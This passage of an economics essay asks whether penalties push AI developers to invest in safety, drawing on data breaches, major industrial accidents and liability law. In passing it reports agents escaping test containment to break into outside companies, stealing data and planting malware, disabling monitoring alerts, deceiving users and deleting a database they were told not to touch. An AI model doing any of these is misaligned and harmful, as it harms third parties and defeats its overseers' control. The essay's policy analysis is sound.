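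The legal response was slower and more hostile. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

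According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public. If that is right, customers couldn't respond to most of the incidents because they didn't know about them.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If misleading each of ten million users counts as a separate violation, the total is $50bn. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how it works. Those orders could cost OpenAI more than the fines, since a court might require expensive safeguards or restrict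 testing.

OpenAI had begun to change its practices before the suit. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. As with companies that improve their security after a data breach, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI acted because it feared a penalty or because it had learned that its containment didn't work.

### Lawsuits over deaths and injuries

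At least one jury has ordered an AI company to pay more than the jury's own estimate of the harm. In August 2025 a Florida jury ruled against Tesla over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury valued the harm at $129m and held Tesla responsible for a third of it, then added $200m in punitive damages. Tesla contested the total of about $243m.

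Tesla's shares fell 1.8% on the day of the award, but the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, so investors hardly reacted. The award was about 0.02% of the company's value of around $1tn. On paper, it made Tesla bear well over 100% of the cost of this one crash. To judge the incentive, we would need to know how many other victims of such crashes received anything, but many of those cases are settled privately or never reach a court.

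The suits against chatbot companies have produced less public information. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several families' cases, including some over the deaths of teenagers. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s, who included some of its keenest users, from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. That restriction might cost the small company more than the settlements, but outsiders can't compare the two because the terms weren't disclosed.

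State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida's attorney general accused the company of concealing serious risks and marketing ChatGPT to children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Boone. The suits allege, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or others.

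OpenAI has changed its products under this pressure. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta welcomed steps the company had taken after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. But less than 14 months later, he sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

A lawsuit costs money to defend and may frighten customers, but until a court rules or the parties settle, anyone can only guess how much the company will have to pay. Companies' promises also call for caution. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified the responses that news articles reported in 6,893 entries from AI incident databases. They warn that a report of a commitment, restriction or payment doesn't establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

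### What a $1.5bn settlement measures

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5bn, the largest sum in this area, because it had downloaded their books from pirate websites. Anthropic had chosen how to obtain its training data, much as Meta chose where to send Europeans' data. Because no AI system had malfunctioned, the payment is a poor guide to what Anthropic would owe if one of its models hurt somebody.

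Anthropic's copyright settlement shows how much plaintiffs can obtain from a frontier developer when conditions favour them. The company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Because the judge had allowed the owners to sue as a group, Anthropic faced potential damages of $360m to $72bn. An award near the top of that range could have destroyed the company, and it settled for about four times the minimum.

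Most people harmed by an AI failure have no comparable law to rely on. They would have to prove what they lost and that the AI system caused it, as data breach victims usually do.

Even a $1.5bn settlement did little to deter Anthropic's investors. In the same week that it announced the terms, the company raised $13bn at a $183bn valuation. The settlement was about 0.8% of that valuation, close to the average percentage fall in share price after a data breach.

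## Whether AI failures would be punished more or less than data breaches

The record of AI failures is still too short to settle the third premise. Other industries have a much longer record of accidents and scandals, from which researchers have learned a good deal about why some cost the company far more than others. A major factor is whether the victims did business with the company.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

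British financial regulators used to investigate companies in secret and then announce the offence, the fine and any compensation on the same day. Because investors learned everything at once, these cases are unusually good for an event study. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011. They dropped cases against individuals and unlisted companies, as well as those where news had leaked or where other news or uncertain compensation could have moved the share price. For the remaining 40, they took the fall in the company's value over three days and subtracted the fine and compensation. They call the remainder the reputational loss, which is close to a pure market penalty.

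| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Average CAR | -2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
| Fine and compensation, as a share of market value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | none (a gain of 0.43%, not significant) |

The companies in the middle column had, for example, sold customers unsuitable mortgage products or delayed news that their investors needed. Most in the right-hand column had failed to check for money laundering or to report trades properly. Investors apparently expected companies to lose some customers for cheating them, but not for failing to stop money launderers.

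With only fourteen cases, the average has a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be a loss of 2%. The gap between the two groups is statistically significant, but it shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.5 when Armour and colleagues control for factors such as company size and the financial crisis. The pattern remains when they add back the less reliable cases, for a total of 80, but the losses are smaller. None of the third-party cases involved a death, so they may be a poor guide to AI failures that kill people.

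Pollution also mostly harms people who have no dealings with the company. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be reputational. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same name by the asset manager Mirova. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% on the first report of an allegation, more than after a typical data breach. So harming strangers can be expensive for shareholders, but the loss seems to come from legal penalties. The falls were larger when the eventual fine or damages were larger, and didn't depend on the type of harm. When Karpoff and colleagues excluded cases that first became public at settlement, only about a fifth of the loss was reputational,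 and that fifth could have been due to chance. In earlier work on fraud, where the victims do deal with the company, they found that lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty.

*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with the same data and with newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty. In the newer cases, the average legal penalty was higher in dollars but lower relative to the companies' value, and share prices fell less than in the older cases.

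If the market doesn't punish companies for harming third parties, regulators have to. A column on the economics site VoxEU about the British study argues that regulators should fine companies much more for harming third parties than for harming customers. In the 40 British cases, companies that harmed third parties paid less in total than those that harmed customers, because they didn't have to compensate anyone.

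Who the victims are can't be the whole explanation, however, because customers are also the victims when hackers steal a company's customer data, yet the average share-price loss is around 1% or less. Blame may account for some of the difference. A company that mis-sells a mortgage has cheated its customers, while a company with a breach can say, with some justification, that it was the victim of a crime. AI developers will be in both positions. They can blame a criminal who misuses their model, but they have no one else to blame if their own agent breaks into another company during a test.

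### What made other accidents expensive

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% that day but reached a record high four months later. At that point investors could still believe that the airline or its pilots were at fault. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Boeing lost 11% of its market value, about $27bn, in two trading days, while the wider market rose. US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months, and by January 2020 Boeing put its costs at $18.6bn.

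At $10m a life, the 346 deaths amount to about $3.5bn of harm, so Boeing's costs were more than five times the harm to the people on board. But about $8.3bn of those costs was for airlines that couldn't use or receive their planes, and the rest was extra production costs. When Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, the agreement included $1.77bn for airlines and $500m for the families of the dead. Boeing's customers were the airlines, not the passengers, but regulators turned the passengers' deaths into a loss for the airlines by grounding the plane.

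BP had to pay for harm to strangers more directly. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's shares lost about half their value in ten weeks, and the company later put its total costs at about $65bn. A 2017 estimate in *Science* put the damage to nature at $17.2bn. That excludes losses to fishermen and hotels, but BP compensated many of them separately, so it may well have paid for all the harm it did.

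American law required BP to pay for the clean-up, plus a penalty for each barrel spilled. It capped most other damages at $75m unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap under heavy political pressure. After a similar spill, a smaller company, or one whose spill attracted less attention, might have paid for a much smaller share of the harm.

Some scandals also hurt uninvolved companies. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen's shares fell by about 35% in two trading days. Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors estimated that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' sales in the United States by roughly 100,000 cars over the following year.

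Losses like these fall on a company's rivals, so they give the company little extra reason to be careful, but they give the rivals a reason to watch each other. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators stopped licensing new reactors for a time and imposed new requirements on every operator. Within the year, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. AI developers could do the same if they thought one company's disaster would lead to regulation of them all.

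### Reasons to expect heavier punishment

Courts can rarely trace a death to a data breach. Some AI failures, however, kill an identifiable person and leave behind a grieving family and a saved conversation. Such failures are easier to report and to sue over than a fraud that could have started with any of several leaked files, and regulators are more likely to act on them. Cruise, for example, lost its California permits after one serious injury.

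Regulators would find it harder to stop the use of an AI model than to ground a plane or take a robotaxi off the road, because a frontier developer in the United States generally needs no licence to release a model. After the Hugging Face attack, California has had to sue and ask a judge to restrict OpenAI's testing.

Business customers may be quicker to leave an AI developer after a failure than shoppers are to leave a retailer after a breach. Many reach a model through a software interface, and some already use several developers' models, so they can move work between them fairly easily. A company whose agent has done something alarming also has to explain to its own customers why it still uses that agent. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told prospective investors that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and expose it to liability and regulatory costs.

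The public is suspicious of AI, which could lead juries and politicians to punish AI failures more harshly. This suspicion has had less effect on investors. The Associated Press's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) describes the company's share sale as the largest ever, despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods.

### Reasons to expect lighter punishment

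The cause of an AI failure can be very hard to prove. A model may give a dangerous answer once and a harmless one the next time. The business that deployed it may have changed its instructions, and the user may have pushed it towards the answer. The developer usually holds the best records, and even these may be incomplete. According to Boone, California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own finding that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

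Many failures may never become public. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the break-ins of 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody had noticed at the time. As with data breaches, developers expect smaller penalties when more failures stay hidden.

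Those disclosures also show how little a customer might gain by switching. Someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the Hugging Face attack would have soon learned that Anthropic's models had done something similar. Only a handful of companies sell models of this quality. Airlines had the same problem with Boeing. Airbus, the only other large maker of comparable jets, had years of orders to fill, so most airlines waited for the MAX to fly again.

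AI harm also often involves someone other than the developer, such as a business that deploys the model badly or a criminal who misuses it. A court then has to divide the blame, and customers may get angry at the company whose name is on the product.

Lastly, some developers still have no publicly traded shares, though fewer than before. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were already listed, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had gone public in June. OpenAI is still private and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Estrada (2026) had reported in September, in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears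 mount*, that the company's chief executive would not rush the listing.

The owners of a private company also lose money when its value falls, but outsiders can see the loss only when the company raises money. OpenAI recently lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4tn to $1.25tn because investors showed less interest than it had expected. If the Hugging Face attack caused the whole reduction, the market penalty would be at least $150bn. But investors were also worried about an AI bubble, so we can't tell from the reduction alone how much the attack contributed.

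Anthropic's share price won't be much use as evidence for a while either. An event study with an estimation window of 120 trading days would not be possible until about May 2027. A 1% loss would also be hard to detect in shares that, on their first day, opened 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it.

### When the harm exceeds what the company can lose

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the judgement-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A firm is judgement-proof if the damages it would owe exceed its assets and insurance. Such a firm has too little reason to take care, because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.

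Suppose a developer worth $500bn causes $5tn of harm. Even if the courts take everything it has, it loses only a tenth of that amount. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1%, a safeguard that halves that chance prevents an average of $2.5bn of harm a year but saves the developer only $250m. The developer would turn down the safeguard if it cost $300m a year, even though it would prevent more than eight times that much harm. Raising the damages to $10tn would not change its decision.

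Shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, and victims can collect only what the company owns, which can be a very different amount. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives the lowest of several press estimates of Anthropic's value, which seem to count different numbers of shares. At that valuation, if a disaster caused $5tn of harm, shareholders' losses would equal at most 26% of it. But most of the $1.3tn is expected future profit, which would disappear in the disaster and couldn't go to victims.

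Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131bn on hand before it listed and had committed to buying roughly $800bn of computing power. If it had failed then, and its suppliers had claimed the full $800bn alongside the victims' $5tn, suppliers and victims would have received about two cents for each dollar they claimed.

Investors know that such disasters are possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway, perhaps because they think the chance is tiny. But limited liability also means that someone who buys $1,000 of shares loses $1,000 if the company goes bankrupt, whether it owes victims $2tn or $20tn.

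Data breaches almost never cause more harm than the breached company could pay for. Equifax's settlement was enormous for a breach, and the company was still worth many times as much. A breached company usually bears a small share of the harm because nobody makes it pay, so a legislature can fix that by raising fines. But if an AI catastrophe did more damage than the developer is worth, higher fines couldn't make the developer pay for all of it.

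### How much regulators can fine an AI developer

The main laws on frontier AI differ widely in how much a regulator can fine a developer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, so the table uses a developer with $33bn in annual revenue as an example.

| Law | Highest fine | For a developer with $33bn of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of general-purpose model developers | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | about $1bn |
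| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | €35m or 7%, whichever is higher | about $2.3bn |
| California, SB 53 | $1m per violation | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | $1m to $3m |
| GDPR, for comparison | €10m or 2%, or €20m or 4% for breaking a basic principle | about $660m or $1.3bn |

Europe could fine a developer about as much for an AI failure as for a data breach. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Fines are unlikely to come close to the maximum, since British Airways paid 0.16% of its revenue for a data breach under a law that allowed 4%.

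The fines under the two US state laws are trivial for a company of this size. California's law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. A $1m fine is a thousandth of that amount. The New York legislature passed fines of up to $10m and $30m, but the governor negotiated them down, and her version takes effect in January 2027.

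These laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents, and they fine developers that don't. A developer that complied and still caused a disaster would owe no fine under these laws. It could still face private lawsuits and claims under older state laws, such as the one California is using to sue OpenAI.

### Strict liability

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. That is hard to prove against an AI developer because experts disagree about what reasonable care is. For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, courts instead apply strict liability, which makes the defendant pay for the harm no matter how careful it was.

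Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI is ultrahazardous because its own developers admit that no precaution removes the risk. He counts at least four break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026, and notes that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. His proposal might let victims recover the full amount from either the company that hosts the model or the one that uses it, so a judge would not have to decide which of them should have been more careful.

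Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage. Stolen data and lost money, the most likely results of an attack by an AI agent, may not qualify. Even under strict liability, a victim would have to show that the model caused the harm, which is often the hardest part.

Strict liability also does little about the judgement-proof problem, and Shavell's analysis suggests that negligence can work better there. The developer in the earlier example is worth $500bn and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $5tn of harm. Under strict liability it pays for a disaster whether or not it has the safeguard, so halving the risk saves it an expected $250m a year. If courts instead applied negligence and accepted the safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that bought it would owe nothing after a disaster and would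 avoid its entire expected loss of $500m a year. It would therefore be willing to pay twice as much for the same protection.

Negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell which safeguards are reasonable. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think courts are better placed to do this than developers might hope. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but a radio cost very little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a court could weigh the cost of an AI safeguard against the full $5tn, even though the developer could never pay that much. But the benefit of a radio was fairly obvious, whereas nobody can yet say with much confidence how far a given safeguard reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe.

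Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear power law. American nuclear operators are liable even for harm that outsiders cause, if the operator's poor security made it possible. Applying that rule to AI would make developers liable for some misuse. But the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's total liability to the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar limit could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety certification. The limit would also cap how much of the harm developers pay for, so certification would have to make up for their weaker incentive to prevent it.

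### Punitive damages for near misses

Another remedy, which the Noema essay proposes, is punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a much larger risk.

In the example, the developer can't pay $4.5tn of the $5tn in damages. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also causes an average of 1,000 small accidents per catastrophe, each doing $10m of harm. Adding $4.5bn to the damages for each small accident would make the developer face the full expected cost. It would go bankrupt after about 110 small accidents, so it would have a strong reason to fix the weakness early.

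American law is a serious obstacle to awards this large. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. For a $10m accident, that allows about $90m, which is 2% of what the scheme needs. However, in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) the court upheld $10m of punitive damages on top of $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's plan could have done much more harm had it succeeded. Whether courts would allow larger awards for AI accidents therefore depends largely on whether judges would accept a possible AI catastrophe as harm of that kind. They might not, because nobody can show that there is one disaster for every 1,000 small accidents rather than for every 10,000 or every million.

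A near miss that hurts nobody usually gives nobody a legal claim, so developers could go unpunished for the incidents that give the most informative warnings. If a small accident could cost $4.5bn, developers would also have a strong reason not to find or disclose any. Freedman and Hadfield want licensed outside experts to check developers' safety, as the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, proposes. Punishing near misses would probably require inspectors like these to find them.

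### Four AI failures compared with a breach

Whether an AI failure would be punished more or less than a data breach depends heavily on the type of failure. The table compares four types with a breach like Target's, in which the company paid for somewhere between 2% and 44% of the harm.

| AI failure | Who suffers | Size of the penalty | Share of the harm paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misleads a customer | The customer of the business that runs it | Much smaller | Higher if the customer complains, otherwise close to zero |
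| An agent deletes a client's data | The client | Smaller for each incident | Probably higher |
| A model helps a criminal attack strangers | Third parties | Probably smaller | Lower |
| A catastrophe | Mostly third parties | Far larger | No higher, and lower as the harm grows |

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a man whose grandmother had just died that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to give him C$812, including interest and fees. He had a screenshot, so the cause was easy to prove, and the award covered essentially all of his loss. But few people would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If one in 50 misled customers did, the airline would pay for about 2% of the total harm. The tribunal also penalized the airline, not whoever had built the chatbot, so a developer would be affected only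 if its business customers complained or left.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. He recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company quickly separated customers' test databases from their live ones. A customer in this position knows at once what happened and who was responsible, which the victim of a data breach often doesn't.

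The legal penalty for an AI failure would usually be small, because software contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees. Suppose a client pays $200,000 a year and loses $5m because of a failure. The supplier refunds a year's fees, and if the client leaves, it also loses perhaps $500,000 of future profit. The total is $700,000, or 14% of the harm. If nine similar clients hear about the failure and leave too, the supplier loses $5.2m, slightly more than the harm. So the total penalty, as a share of the harm, is probably larger for an AI failure than for a data breach, as long as clients talk to each other and can switch to another supplier.

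If someone uses a model to break into a hospital, the patients can't punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, and they may never learn that the attacker used AI, or which model it was. American courts are often reluctant to hold one company liable for another person's crime. Breached companies still pay something when criminals hack them, but they had a duty to protect particular people's data, and the law requires them to notify those people afterwards. A developer has no comparable group of people it must protect or notify.

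I therefore expect a smaller penalty than for a breach, unless people die and the model's role becomes public. Over time, developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen such an attack. Porcaro notes that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude. If an agent attacks the hospital without anyone telling it to, the developer can't blame a criminal, and the penalty should be larger.

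The penalty for **a catastrophe** would be far larger than for any breach. The developer would probably go bankrupt, its executives might face prosecution, and governments could shut down or take over its rivals' work. If a million people died, the harm would be $10tn at $10m a life, and a developer worth $1.3tn would lose at most 13% of that. That share is within the range for Target's breach, where the company ignored at most a few billion dollars of losses to ordinary card customers and, on the highest estimate, about $15bn. A developer that bore 13% of the harm from this catastrophe would be ignoring $8.7tn.

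## What weak penalties imply for voluntary safety spending

The fourth premise is that developers' voluntary safety spending depends on the penalties they expect. A simple model shows roughly how strong this dependence would be for a developer that cared only about money.

### How much a profit-seeking developer would spend

Suppose a developer that spends nothing on safety has a chance p₀ of causing a disaster in a given year, and that spending x lowers the chance to

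p₀ × e^(−kx)

Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, as in one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, and a higher k means that money buys more safety. If a disaster would cost the developer L, it wants to make the sum of its spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

x + p₀ × e^(−kx) × L

The sum is smallest when

x = (1/k) × ln(k × p₀ × L)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The product k × p₀ × L is the number of dollars that the first dollar of spending saves. If it is below 1, the developer should spend nothing.

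Suppose a developer is worth $500bn, p₀ is 2%, and k is 0.5 per $1bn, so each $1bn spent on safety removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

| Loss the developer takes into account | Saved by the first dollar | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn (1% of its value) | $0.05 | nothing | 2% |
| $500bn (all of its value) | $5 | $3.2bn | 0.4% |
| $5tn (all the harm) | $50 | $7.8bn | 0.04% |

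In the first row, the disaster costs the company about the same share of its value as companies lose on average after a data breach. In the second, it destroys the company. The third row shows the spending that would be best for everyone if the disaster did $5tn of harm. A developer that considers only its own survival, as in the second row, spends $4.6bn a year less than this and runs ten times the risk. Spending the extra $4.6bn would reduce the expected harm from $20bn a year to $2bn.

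In this example, the developer spends nothing on safety unless the penalty exceeds $100bn, a fifth of the company's value. Doubling a $5bn penalty would therefore not change its spending. Above $100bn, each doubling adds about $1.4bn of spending.

These results depend heavily on k, which nobody has measured. If safety work were a hundred times as effective, even a $5bn penalty would justify spending $32m, which would cut the chance of disaster to 0.4%. So a developer facing weak penalties may still buy cheap, effective protection and skip only the expensive kind.

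Managers' estimate of the risk, p₀, matters as much as the penalty, because the formula multiplies the two. Managers who put p₀ at 0.2% would spend nothing on safety, even to save a $500bn company. If they put it at 20%, they would spend $7.8bn, the same amount society would want them to spend if p₀ were 2%.

The model also assumes the penalty is the same however careful the developer was. If courts and customers would forgive a careful developer, developers would have another reason to take care.

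### What a delay costs in a race

Safety work can take a developer time as well as money, and customers may go elsewhere during the delay. The losses from a delay come soon and are almost certain, but the developer may never have to pay a penalty.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn, so six weeks of sales come to almost $8bn. Suppose a six-week delay sends a tenth of those sales to rivals, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit. The delay then costs about $400m. If failure carries a $5bn penalty, the delay would have to lower the chance of failure by eight percentage points to justify that cost, which is impossible if the chance is only 2%. If failure would destroy a $500bn company, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough. A penalty that arrives five years later counts for half as much if the company discounts the future by 15% a year.

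Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*, first released in 2013. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. The value of e measures how much teams mind losing, and when e is 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

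If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it chose any more safety than that, the team in second place would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader takes so little care that the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.2, it can afford to be completely safe. When the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each team's safety is proportional to 1/(n × e), where n is the number of teams. Five teams then choose two-fifths as much safety as two teams would.

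A company that cares only about its shareholders may be close to an e of 1. Its shareholders get nothing if it loses the race so badly that it goes bankrupt, or if it wins and causes a catastrophe that bankrupts it. A fine on the company can't make the catastrophe any worse for them. Prosecuting its executives could give the people in charge a separate reason to be careful.

The model probably overstates the danger in today's market, where several developers sell similar products and one that falls behind for two months can win its customers back. It also assumes that care always slows a team down. But real leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

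Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much the race holds Anthropic back. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer could use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is about a fifth of the period he suggests for everyone.

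### Which failures a developer would try to prevent

Penalties are often out of proportion to the harm. For example, Bard's mistake about a telescope cost Alphabet about $100bn of market value. The table applies the spending formula to two invented failures, with k still at 0.5 per $1bn.

| | Embarrassing product error | Attack on strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance if the developer spends nothing | 50% | 20% |
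| Cost to the developer | $5bn | $1bn |
| Total harm | $1bn | $50bn |
| What the developer spends to prevent it | $450m | nothing |
| What would be best for society | nothing | $3.2bn |

The product error costs the developer more than the total harm it causes, because rivals gain the customers the developer loses. The developer spends $450m to prevent this error and nothing to prevent an attack that does 50 times as much harm.

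Heavier penalties for visible errors could make the public less safe. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 paper that employees who are paid for the tasks their employer can measure may neglect the others. A developer has limited skilled staff and computing power. If customers punish wrong answers more harshly, the developer may move people from work on rare attacks to work on reducing those errors.

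Some safety work benefits both customers and strangers. An agent that stays within its instructions is less likely to delete a client's database or break into another company's systems. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, keeps them from commercial rivals as well as criminals. Monitoring agents while they work can catch both costly mistakes and attacks.

Other safety work mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers. Filters that block questions about dangerous viruses prevent few errors that customers would notice, and they annoy biologists who have good reasons to ask. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon give the developer nothing to sell. When a developer researches safety methods that any developer can use, much of the benefit goes to others, as Takshashila Institution points out. A developer that listened only to its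 customers would put much less effort into this work than into reliable agents and content filters that prevent embarrassment.

### What developers have given up for safety

In late 2026 the two largest independent developers each accepted a delay that no law required. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. No incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

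Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Even if each of those 100 people costs $2m a year, the total is $200m, or 0.3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The delay probably costs more, and using the earlier guess of $400m, the two together come to about $600m. In the model, a developer would spend less than that if it faced a $5bn penalty, but $3.2bn to save a $500bn company. The $600m leaves out the safety work Anthropic was already doing, and the model's numbers are only illustrative.

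The delay may do little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but this doesn't show that investors reward caution. They may have been reacting to rumours, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption using AI. The following Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors may also have already known about the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus had mentioned a security delay of more than a month, apparently the same one. If so, the essay told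 investors little new about the delay's cost.

In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product. Its head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). But OpenAI kept the base model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision cost it weeks of sales rather than the whole investment.

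Both companies chose safety work that also protects their business. If Anthropic's weights were stolen, a rival would get the company's most valuable asset for free. An AI agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, regardless of its effect on third parties. These decisions are therefore weaker evidence of concern for third parties than a delay that protected only third parties would be.

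Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the companies are doing enough. Axios reported on 24 November that many no longer believed their company's strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

Few good figures exist on total safety spending. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Companies can also miss the figures they announce. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the company had never delivered the promised share.

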